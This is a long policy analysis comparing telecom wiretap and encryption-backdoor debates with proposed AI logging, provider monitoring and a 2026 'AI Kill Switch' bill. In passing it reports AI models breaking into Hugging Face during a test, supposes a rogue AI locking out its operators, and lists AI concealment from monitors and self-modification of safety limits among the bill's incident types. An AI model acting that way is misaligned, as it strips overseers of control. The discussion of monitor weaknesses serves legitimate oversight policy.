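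Landau's more basic objection is that "adding wiretapping to a telephone switch creates an architected security breach." The switch can then copy a call to a third party without the callers noticing, which is what an illegal eavesdropper needs. Landau, Blaze and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explained why the new function would also be badly protected. A carrier does not rely on wiretap software to run its business, so it has little reason to pay for careful engineering. Few friendly outsiders can examine the software and report mistakes. Criminals and spies have the most to gain from finding a hole, and they will keep it to themselves.

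This argument is more useful than the general point that all software has flaws, because it predicts that wiretap functions will be less secure than the systems around them. The available evidence fits this prediction but does not prove it. A former National Security Agency (NSA) official told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested, but ordinary switches might have done no better. The argument applies only to functions that a company has no use for itself, which matters for AI.

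### The Clipper chip and *Keys Under Doormats*

CALEA left encryption alone. The government's plan for encryption was the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting voice and data that the NSA developed and the government proposed in 1993. The chip would protect conversations from ordinary eavesdroppers, but the government could still decrypt them with legal authority. The wider policy became known as key escrow, in which a trusted party holds a copy of every user's key and hands it over when an agency presents a valid order.

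Many of the specialists who later wrote *Keys Under Doormats* studied key escrow in 1997 and concluded that nobody could yet build it securely on a national scale. The keys would have to be kept extremely secret but be available at short notice around the clock. A dishonest employee could leak them, and one successful break-in could expose everyone. Internet companies objected to the cost and the risk, and the European Union also resisted. The US government abandoned key escrow in 2000, during the dotcom boom.

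Clipper failed commercially and politically before criminals or spies had much chance to attack it, but writers now cite it as proof that government access leads to break-ins. In 1994, Blaze discovered a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while shutting the government out. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a 2026 opinion piece, wrongly describes the flaw as one that let unauthorised people exploit the government's way in. The flaw is good evidence that experts can get such a design wrong, but it does not show that outsiders got in.

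In 2015, when American and British leaders again asked for a way into encrypted services, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in reply. They objected to what they called exceptional access, a guaranteed way for agencies to reach the data, but did not dispute that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance orders.

- It would reverse good security practice. Many services now delete each encryption key straight after use, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. A service that guarantees access later has to keep something that can unlock them.
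- It would make systems more complicated, and complexity produces flaws. Secrecy makes this worse because engineers find it hard to test a function that they are supposed to hide.
- It would create concentrated targets. Engineers normally keep a very valuable key offline or divide it among several people, but police want access quickly, which rules out both precautions.

Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If Britain can require access, so can China, and a company with users in both countries would have to decide whose orders to obey.

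The report did not change the FBI's position. After the Salt Typhoon break-ins of 2024, the bureau was still promoting what it called "responsibly managed encryption". Andrew Crocker of EFF dismissed this as the same position it had held for more than thirty years, according to Slashdot's *Was the US Telecom Breach Inevitable, Proving Backdoors Can't Be Secure?*, which reposts an article from The Intercept.

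### The same objections, applied to AI shutdown

CyberScoop calls the AI Kill Switch Act a demand for a backdoor, "a deliberately engineered vulnerability" that attackers will look for. It concedes that the comparison with Clipper has limits, because Clipper might have let outsiders read private messages, whereas a shutdown duty might let them turn off a service that people need. A false shutdown would do more damage as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). CyberScoop also expects foreign governments to avoid American AI if Washington can order it switched off. Its sharpest criticism is that the bill may not cover the incident used to justify it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the draft exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

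The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) starts from a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. On this view, a kill switch would fail in the emergency its supporters fear and meanwhile endanger important infrastructure.

Both pieces conclude too quickly that the ability to stop a model creates a new vulnerability. An intruder who takes over a provider's control systems can already cut off its customers, with or without a mandate. A statute would add to that danger if it created a new route to the controls, such as a direct connection for a government department, or if it required the company to act too fast to check whether an order was genuine. It would give an attacker much less to use if officials sent orders to the company and its own staff carried them out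 with their usual tools. The locked-out servers are a better objection, because they show that a shutdown duty is worth little unless somebody tests the shutdown against a system that resists it.

### Relying on what companies already do

Instead of requiring the capability, a lawmaker could change companies' incentives to build it. Companies have already built a good deal of it without a mandate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt one request, one agent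 or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials an agent would need to continue.

These measures are uneven, though. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic said that its monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial. OpenAI improved its procedures only after a serious failure. Nothing prevents either company from weakening its controls if they prove expensive or slow down a product.

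CyberScoop says Congress should require adversarial testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, along with stronger security and clear liability for harm. The Washington Examiner piece also prefers testing, security and resilience. Testing has stronger evidence behind it. Axios reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Landau also wants specialists to attack wiretap systems before carriers deploy them and regularly afterwards.

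Liability is less convincing for the worst cases. A catastrophe might cost far more than a company is worth, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent once the damages exceed what the company could pay. Liability may well be enough for more ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's database.

Landau also suggests that the government use its power as a customer. A 2021 executive order set cybersecurity requirements for federal contractors without imposing them on everyone. An agency that buys AI services could similarly insist on a tested shutdown procedure and usable logs. This would cover only companies that want the contracts, but it would let officials find out what works before Congress writes it into law.

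### Where the telecom comparison holds

The arguments about telephones and encryption depend on how much a mandate would change the service. CALEA required a function that telephone switches lacked. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a provider would have to weaken that protection to comply with a mandate for access. AI services vary more, and the same statute could affect them quite differently.

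| Where the model runs | What a mandate would change | How well the telecom objections apply |
|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers, with readable prompts | How long the provider keeps records, how reliable its controls are, who can demand their use | Partly: the provider already has access, but the other risks remain |
| On servers protected by confidential computing | For logging, the isolation itself; for shutdown, very little | Fully for content, weakly for shutdown |
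| On the user's own hardware | The user's machine or the chips in it | Fully |

Hosted models are the easiest case for a mandate. Their providers can usually read prompts and cut off access already, so the objection that a mandate creates new access to content is much weaker than it was for telephones. The argument about incentives is also much weaker, as long as the law relies on functions the company uses every day. A provider that suspends fraudulent accounts each morning will notice if its suspension tool breaks, but it might not notice a fault in a separate system built only for a regulator.

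Storage is an important exception. A provider that reads a prompt to answer it need not keep a copy. If a law makes it keep every prompt for a year, an intruder can steal a year of conversations instead of perhaps a few days' worth. CALEA never required carriers to store the calls they intercepted, so a broad logging duty could create a larger target than the wiretap mandate did. Abelson and colleagues wrote that their analysis also covered systems that give access to unencrypted data, and that being able to look back over a year of data puts all of it at risk.

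Concerns about government reach and misuse also remain, even though the technology already existed. The June order against Anthropic affected users all over the world, and other countries could make their own demands once companies had a standard procedure for meeting them. An official with a lawful way to demand records or a shutdown can also use it against a critic or a competitor's product. A statute can reduce these dangers with rules about who may give an order and on what grounds.

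For logging, confidential computing raises almost the same debate as encryption did. A compute provider that cannot see its customers' data cannot log their prompts unless someone weakens the isolation or gives it a key. The drafter might avoid this problem by placing the duty on the model provider, if that company can still read the prompts. If the model provider has used the same hardware to block its own access, a duty to record content would amount to key escrow, with all the difficulties that specialists identified in 1997. A shutdown requirement does not raise this problem, because the compute provider can stop a customer's machines without reading anything on them.

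The comparison is closest for a model that runs on the user's own hardware. No company handles the requests, so a mandate would have to alter the machine. *CALEA II* (Adida, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) examined the risks of a similar step in telecom policy, extending wiretap duties to endpoints, the devices and software at each end of a conversation. The technical problem is the same. Anyone who controls a device can try to remove a function that works against them, and a function placed in millions of devices is hard to repair after someone finds a flaw. Blaze, Landau and three other contributors to *CALEA II* also signed *Keys Under Doormats*, so the two reports are not independent opinions. The sponsors' own evidence concerns models whose weights the developer keeps to itself, not models on users' hardware. Lieu told CNBC that "advanced closed-weight models" were doing the hacking,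 according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

O'Gara and colleagues propose chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that an authority could stop large-scale computing even where no cooperative company was in charge. Like a wiretap function in a 1990s telephone switch, this would be a new capability in equipment that lacks it. They argue for developing it early because chips take years to design and sell, much as Comey argued for planning interception in advance. The controls would apply only to high-end data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so they would do little about smaller models on home computers.

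O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to create options that governments could later decide not to use. That supports funding the research but does not yet justify mandating the result. They also warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance, and that the chips would have to withstand physical tampering by attackers as capable as states. Abelson and colleagues advised legislators to reject exceptional access until its supporters had produced a concrete technical proposal that outsiders could examine for weaknesses and hidden costs. A licensing mandate for chips should meet the same condition. It could not have done so when O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025, because tamper resistance was still an open research problem.

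## Requiring logs and usage monitoring from AI and cloud providers

Hosted models don't need such hardware because their providers already store prompts and replies, scan them for abuse with software, and keep whatever is flagged. Each company largely decides how long to keep these records and whom to exempt, and both Anthropic and OpenAI changed their terms in 2026.

### What model providers keep today

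A business such as the letting agency uses a model through the provider's API, an interface for software. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of this traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses, and the labels OpenAI's safety software has given them. Some features keep separate copies. For example, a saved conversation remains until the customer deletes it.

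Thirty days is also the standard retention period in Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. When people on its consumer plans delete their chats, Anthropic removes the chats from its systems within 30 days. But if they have let Anthropic use their chats to improve its models, it may keep copies without their names for up to five years.

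For most of its own models, Google Cloud uses software to check requests first and may log a customer's prompts only if something looks suspicious, according to its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. It keeps those logs for up to 90 days. For the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models that it resells, Google logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days. Logging only suspicious traffic leaves much less for a thief to steal, but investigators who discover a new kind of attack cannot search last month's traffic for earlier examples.

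Business customers can often opt out of some of this logging and monitoring. OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or responses after answering. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for its ordinary models, and Microsoft lets its managed customers apply to modify abuse monitoring. Ordinary users have no equivalent. Zero retention never applied to the Free, Plus, Go or Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

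Zero retention also has exceptions. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps any image its software flags as possible abuse material and has a person review it. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations even for customers with zero retention, and it also keeps the results of its safety checks on their traffic. A drafter who reads only the headline terms could easily underestimate what these companies hold.

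### The dispute over compulsory retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped routinely offering zero retention for its most capable models and began requiring customers who used them to accept 30 days of storage on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Each variation might pass for a clumsy question, but together they are obviously an attack. Attackers may likewise divide an espionage campaign among several accounts.

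This is the best argument for storing content, because software that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect it to other requests. But many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. OpenAI and Anthropic then each offered a compromise. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes Anthropic's change to customers' complaints.

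In both systems, the text can stay in storage that the customer controls while the AI company's software scans it for patterns. In the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's employees learn only what type of activity caused an alert and how serious it seems. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sending alerts straight to the customer, whose staff investigate. Many of these customers work under rules about who may see legal or medical material, and their staff are already cleared to see it.

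A statute can let one party hold the records while another runs the detector. Requiring every provider to build a central archive of prompts would needlessly rule this out. The arrangement does depend on an honest customer. It suits a bank whose employee has lost a password, but a fraud ring posing as a business would receive the alerts about itself. For such cases, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its employees may then read the conversations that its software flags.

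The promise also applies more to people than to machines. Software that looks for patterns in a conversation has to read it in some form, so it still matters a great deal who controls that software.

### What compute providers can see

A firm that rents out chips sees much less. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists what cloud companies already collect for their own business: which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips connect, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such measurements with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests assumed that customers weren't disguising their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who do. Accuracy also falls when a customer divides a job among several providers.

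Cloud customers can prevent providers from reading their data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys, which protect stored data. Confidential computing also protects data while a chip is processing it. On such a system, for instance, Amazon's maintenance staff can use only a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

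A cloud company sees far more when it resells a model. Google does not encrypt its abuse logs with the customer's key, so a customer who has encrypted every file may still leave a month of prompts that Google can read. The company responsible for the records also varies. Anthropic handles the stored text if a business uses Claude through Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud, but the text stays with Amazon if the business uses the same model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for reselling models. A duty on "the developer of the model" would miss Amazon's logs, so it would be safer to place the duty on whichever company receives the prompt in readable form and returns the answer.

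### The EU's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act already contains a logging duty, but it covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 is a design duty. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks, trace major changes and monitor how it is working.
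- Article 19 makes the system's provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and makes them monitor its operation.

Suppose a bank (the deployer) uses an AI system built by another firm (the provider) to score loan applications. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to produce a log, but does not specify whether each entry must include the applicant's whole file. The Act gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For those systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Like CALEA, the Act mostly requires a result and leaves the details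 to standards.

Six months may be too short for the bank's customers. Someone who is refused a loan in March and learns in November that the system had a fault could find the records gone. The Act says the retention period must suit the system's purpose, so the bank may have to keep the records longer, but a drafter could remove the doubt by linking the period to the time people have to complain.

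Unlike the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI do, these articles are meant to help people reconstruct what a system did when it harmed someone. They do not require a company to search its users' conversations for signs of crime. They also do not require a general chatbot to record every conversation, unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

These requirements have not yet started to apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days before then moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay resembles the one that followed CALEA, and it means there is no record of compliance to learn from.

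### The American draft rule

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report some of their activity. The proposal resembled the rules that make banks check who is opening an account. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had to tell the department. According to Lu, the report would have included the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

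Most of that is ordinary billing information. The hard part was deciding which training runs to report. A provider can measure how much computing a customer has used, but the draft also referred to what the model might be able to do. Its examples of malicious activity included flooding a website with traffic, tricking people into giving up information and generating misinformation. Almost any capable language model could help with the last two. The draft left the technical test to the Secretary of Commerce, and Lu argues that applying it might have required looking at customers' training data. Lu would limit reporting to objective measurements such as processing power and training time, partly for constitutional reasons.

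The AI part of the draft was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalised the rule. (Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order came three days later and set up a review of actions taken under the revoked order.) The customer-identification part was also based on an order from Trump's first term, so it kept some legal support after the revocation.

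The rule that would have made cloud companies report foreign training runs under the Biden order was still a draft, so Ansari goes too far in writing that the order showed such reporting to be feasible in practice. The episode is better evidence that a duty's legal form affects how long it lasts. A duty based on an executive order can disappear on a new president's first day, whereas CALEA has lasted through five changes of president because Congress would have to repeal it.

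### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose four permanent roles for compute providers. They compare these roles to the duties of airlines, which maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

A compute provider would act as a securer by protecting its data centres and its customers' model weights from thieves, and as a record keeper by logging how much computing each customer used. It would act as a verifier by checking customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a training run reported as small really was small. It would also act as an enforcer by restricting customers who broke the rules.

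These roles need very different amounts of information, so a legislature can adopt one without the others. Better security requires no new records about customers, and record keeping can use billing data. Verification is more intrusive, because checking some claims requires access to the customer's code and data. The proposal is strongest on who the customer is and how much computing they use, which an inspector can check against invoices.

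The proposal's main weakness is that customers can split their work between providers or move it abroad. If the law required a report once a customer had used a certain amount of computing, a company could use 60 per cent of that amount with each of two providers, and neither would have to report it. Only an authority that combined their figures would notice. A drafter could require an early notice at, say, half the threshold. Ansari describes a similar proposal, in which providers count chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a limit without looking at customers' data or code. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on other countries adopting it, since customers could otherwise move their work abroad.

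Compute providers are not neutral either, because several develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with AI companies, including Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own data centres, but the company would then be reporting on itself, so someone independent would need to check its figures.

Compute records also reveal little about misuse of a finished model. Training a leading model takes so much computing that it shows up in a data centre's records, whereas a fraudster who asks a hosted chatbot for a thousand fake invoices uses a trivial amount. Compute records can therefore help an authority find out who is building powerful models, but to learn how people use them, it will need information from the companies that receive the prompts.

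### Monitoring inside the chip

Chip-level monitoring might deal with customers who evade or mislead a cloud provider. A chip could count its own operations and produce a report its owner could not alter. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could also help prove where they are, which other chips they are connected to, and what data or methods went into training a model.

Very few of these monitoring mechanisms are ready to use. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms, and most of those that work today do not need new chips. Cloud billing records can be used now. Software that recognises AI training can be too, provided that customers cooperate. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study shows how often they would raise false alarms. Identity checks need engineering work and coordination between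 providers, but no fundamental research.

Counting operations on the chip still needs research and development. Engineers have proposed three ways to do it:

1. Reuse the counters that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have for measuring performance. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and the chip's own control software can reach them.
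2. Put many small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of them, but they would have no single protective casing.
3. Route everything through one guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This is easier to protect physically, but everything then depends on one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

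Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. A law passed now would have little effect for five and a half to eight years. For now, a drafter who wants records of computing has to get them from the cloud companies.

### Choosing what to record

A drafter can choose from four main kinds of record and require different ones from different companies. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and model providers usually keep content for up to 30 days. The other retention periods below are judgements about how long each kind of record stays useful.

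| Record | What it can reveal | What it exposes if stolen | How long it needs keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Who is behind an account, and whether a banned customer has come back | Names, addresses and payment details, plus a list of who uses the service | While the account is open, and one or two years after |
| Amount of compute | Large training runs and sudden growth | A company's spending and hints about its plans, but no conversations | Several years, because large projects are long and the risk is low |
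| Request metadata | Stolen passwords, bulk automated use, accounts acting together | People's habits, such as who used a debt-advice chatbot at 3 a.m. | Six months to a year |
| Full prompts and outputs | What a user asked for and what the model did | Medical questions, contracts, program code, private confessions | About 30 days, and longer only for conversations under investigation |

Metadata can reveal signs of misuse without the content of requests. If an account that normally sends 50 requests a day from Leeds sends 4,000 overnight from somewhere else, the provider has good reason to suspect a stolen password. It would need the content to learn that all 4,000 were for fake messages about undelivered parcels. A sensible law could let metadata trigger a short period of content storage for that account only.

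A statute needs to separate content from metadata carefully, because OpenAI counts the results of its safety software as metadata. A label such as "possible self-harm" comes from reading the conversation and may be the most sensitive fact in it. If a statute gave weaker protection to metadata and did not define the word, a company could delete a teenager's messages after a month and keep the label for years. Drafters should treat any label that software derives from content as content.

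Telecom retention laws mostly did not require carriers to store what people said or wrote. The EU's 2006 directive made carriers keep only metadata on everybody's calls and emails, for six months to two years. The EU's highest court still struck it down in 2014, partly because it covered people with no connection to any crime. A rule requiring AI providers to keep every prompt would also cover mostly innocent people, and providers would be storing what those people wrote.

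### When a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats

A US court has already imposed something close to such a duty on OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order had no end date, and it applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The news organisations suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

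OpenAI said the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were exempt, and OpenAI had no data to preserve for API customers with zero retention. The order therefore mainly affected individuals and small businesses, who had no part in the lawsuit and had relied on being able to delete their data. One user tried to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected that description because a private company was keeping the data for one lawsuit and was not handing it to the government.

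District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days. But it had to keep the data it had already saved, which could include messages that users had deleted in July. It also had to continue preserving data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

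Wang was right that preserving data is different from surveillance. OpenAI kept the chats separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them. Still, when data is kept for one purpose, people ask to use it for others. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. OpenAI already had those older conversations, so they did not come from the preservation order, but their disclosure shows how readily a court will use stored prompts.

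A 30-day statutory retention period would not be a firm limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to keep data longer when the law requires it, and a single lawsuit can extend a month indefinitely for millions of people. Legislators who require companies to store content should also specify whether parties to private lawsuits can obtain it, require courts to consider preserving only a sample before ordering a company to keep everything, and set a date by which the company must delete what it kept. Companies should tell users promptly if deleting their content no longer erases it.

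### Why most alarms would be false

Monitoring requires storing conversations and deciding which ones look dangerous. Dangerous users are so rare that even a fairly accurate reviewer can flag more harmless users than dangerous ones.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm. Its detector catches 99 per cent of these accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others.

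- Dangerous accounts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless accounts flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 = about 100,000

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, although the detector is very accurate by ordinary standards. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for nine people. The detector could wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless accounts if half of its flags were to be correct. Real detectors may do much worse, as Anthropic's test of its own monitoring showed.

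A second check helps, but most of the flagged accounts would still be harmless. Suppose it keeps 99 per cent of the dangerous accounts and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves 98 real cases among roughly 1,000 false ones. The result could be worse, because this calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily flag a crime novelist who asks how a poisoner might avoid suspicion.

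Monitoring works better when it covers fewer, higher-risk accounts. If the same detector covered only 10,000 accounts with access to an unusually dangerous function, and ten of their users were planning harm, it would flag about ten dangerous accounts and ten harmless ones. A small team could examine all twenty in an afternoon. Requiring a court order gives wiretapping a similar benefit, because a suspect against whom police already have evidence is far more likely to be involved in a crime than a random subscriber.

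Under the first set of figures, a law requiring providers to report every flag to the government automatically would give the authorities the names of about 100,000 harmless people, many of them novelists, toxicology students or security testers. The reports would also include the 99 dangerous users, but investigators would have no quick way to find them. If a flag turned out to be mistaken, the provider could delete its own record but not the one held by the police.

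The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material is a poor model for reporting suspicious conversations with AI. An illegal image is itself evidence of an offence, and a trained reviewer can usually recognise one, whereas a question about poisons is evidence of very little until the reviewer knows why the person asked it. For ambiguous conversations like this, the law should require a report only after a trained person has read the conversation and found signs of a real plan, such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials. Software could still act alone where a mistake is easy to undo, for instance by slowing an account until a reviewer has looked at it.

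Penalties will affect the result as much as the wording of the duty. If a company faces a large fine for each dangerous user it fails to report and nothing for a false report, its lawyers will tell it to report everyone. A drafter can reduce that pressure by protecting companies from penalties when they review flags carefully but sometimes get one wrong, and by requiring companies to tell the regulator how many of their reports were mistaken.

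## Requiring the ability to throttle or shut down a model

Slowing one suspicious account until a reviewer has looked at it is a mild form of shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to do much more, up to switching a model off for everyone. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. As of December 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

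### Which companies the bill covers

In the U.S. House of Representatives print of 13 July 2026, the duty applies only to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the system in the previous calendar year. A covered system is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

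The bill covers a company only if it meets both money thresholds. It excludes a company that spent $2 billion on computing but earned only $400 million from the resulting model, and one that earned $5 billion from a model that cost $60 million in computing. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition may temporarily exempt the newest models. A model that goes on sale in January earned nothing in the year before, so it would escape the duty until the following January if the bill counts each model's revenue separately, but not if it counts all of a company's covered models together. The wording allows either reading, and a drafter could resolve the ambiguity by counting revenue from all of the company's AI products.

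The condition about products is also awkward. A software firm that earns $600 million from an assistant built on another company's model would have to comply, even though it could disconnect only its own assistant. The condition would not cover a compute provider that only rents out chips, but it would probably cover one that resells models.

The bill is less clear about models that a company has not released. Offering a system to third parties is part of its definition of a covered company, but not of a covered system. A company that qualifies because of its public model might therefore have the same duty for one it is still testing, although Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. A drafter who wants to cover unreleased models should mention them explicitly.

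### What a company would have to be able to do

The bill requires four abilities:

- Stop inference.
- End users' access to the system.
- Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use.
- Shut the system down.

The terms "ending access," "stopping inference" and "shutting down" overlap and are left undefined. Ending access would cut off customers, but the company's own staff and automated agents could keep running the model. Stopping inference would halt that use too. Shutting down might mean only stopping inference, or it might also include turning off the tools and software around the model. A company needs to know which of these it must be able to do, because it has to build and rehearse each one.

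Suspending a pattern of use means blocking a type of activity across many accounts, such as attempts to find the same weakness in hundreds of websites. Either the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security could identify the pattern, and a risk that it breaks the company's terms of service would be enough to suspend it. The company would therefore need a tool that can block activity based on an official's description.

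The mandatory list omits throttling, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill's text includes throttling only among the graduated responses that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. These include slowing the model, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A rule that required only the four blunter abilities would still satisfy the statute. The mandatory list should include the milder responses because they do the most to protect lawful users.

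The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would write the rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would have only 90 days to issue the rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies could have to comply for three months before they see the guidance.

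### What counts as an incident

The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
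- There is a loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The second kind of incident requires a disaster, but loss of control requires no harm at all. Read literally, the definition of loss of control could include a shop's chatbot that a customer has tricked into approving refunds. Any order would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown over refunds is unlikely, but the company might still have to report every such case. Yet a criminal could use a model that follows instructions to steal $50 million without clearly causing a covered incident. Requiring a risk of serious harm for loss of control would exclude most of the trivial cases. Misuse needs a lower damage threshold, at least for measures aimed at a single account.

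The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, who supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the graduated responses that the Secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare. If officials learned that someone was about to use a model in an attack, they could not issue an order unless they determined that some other incident, such as concealment, had already occurred.

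The exemption for testing, which CyberScoop criticised, may be narrower than it looks. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exemption arguably no longer covers a model that escapes during a test. However, the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without requiring a controlled environment. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exemption as soon as the system affects anything outside the test environment.

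### Reports, orders and fines

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is reasonable for a full account of what went wrong but far too long in an emergency, because the Secretary cannot respond to an incident that nobody has reported. A better rule would require a brief notice within, say, 24 hours and the full report by day 15.

Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must also, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the measurements and records a system produces as it runs), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review.

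Preserving the weights lets investigators run the model again under controlled conditions. But a model shut down as too dangerous would still exist, and a thief who copied the weights could run it. The bill also requires the company to keep telemetry, but does not say whether that includes users' prompts or when the company may delete it. A cautious company might keep every conversation indefinitely, much as OpenAI had to do for several months in 2025. The statute should limit preservation to the accounts and period under investigation, and set a date for deletion or review.

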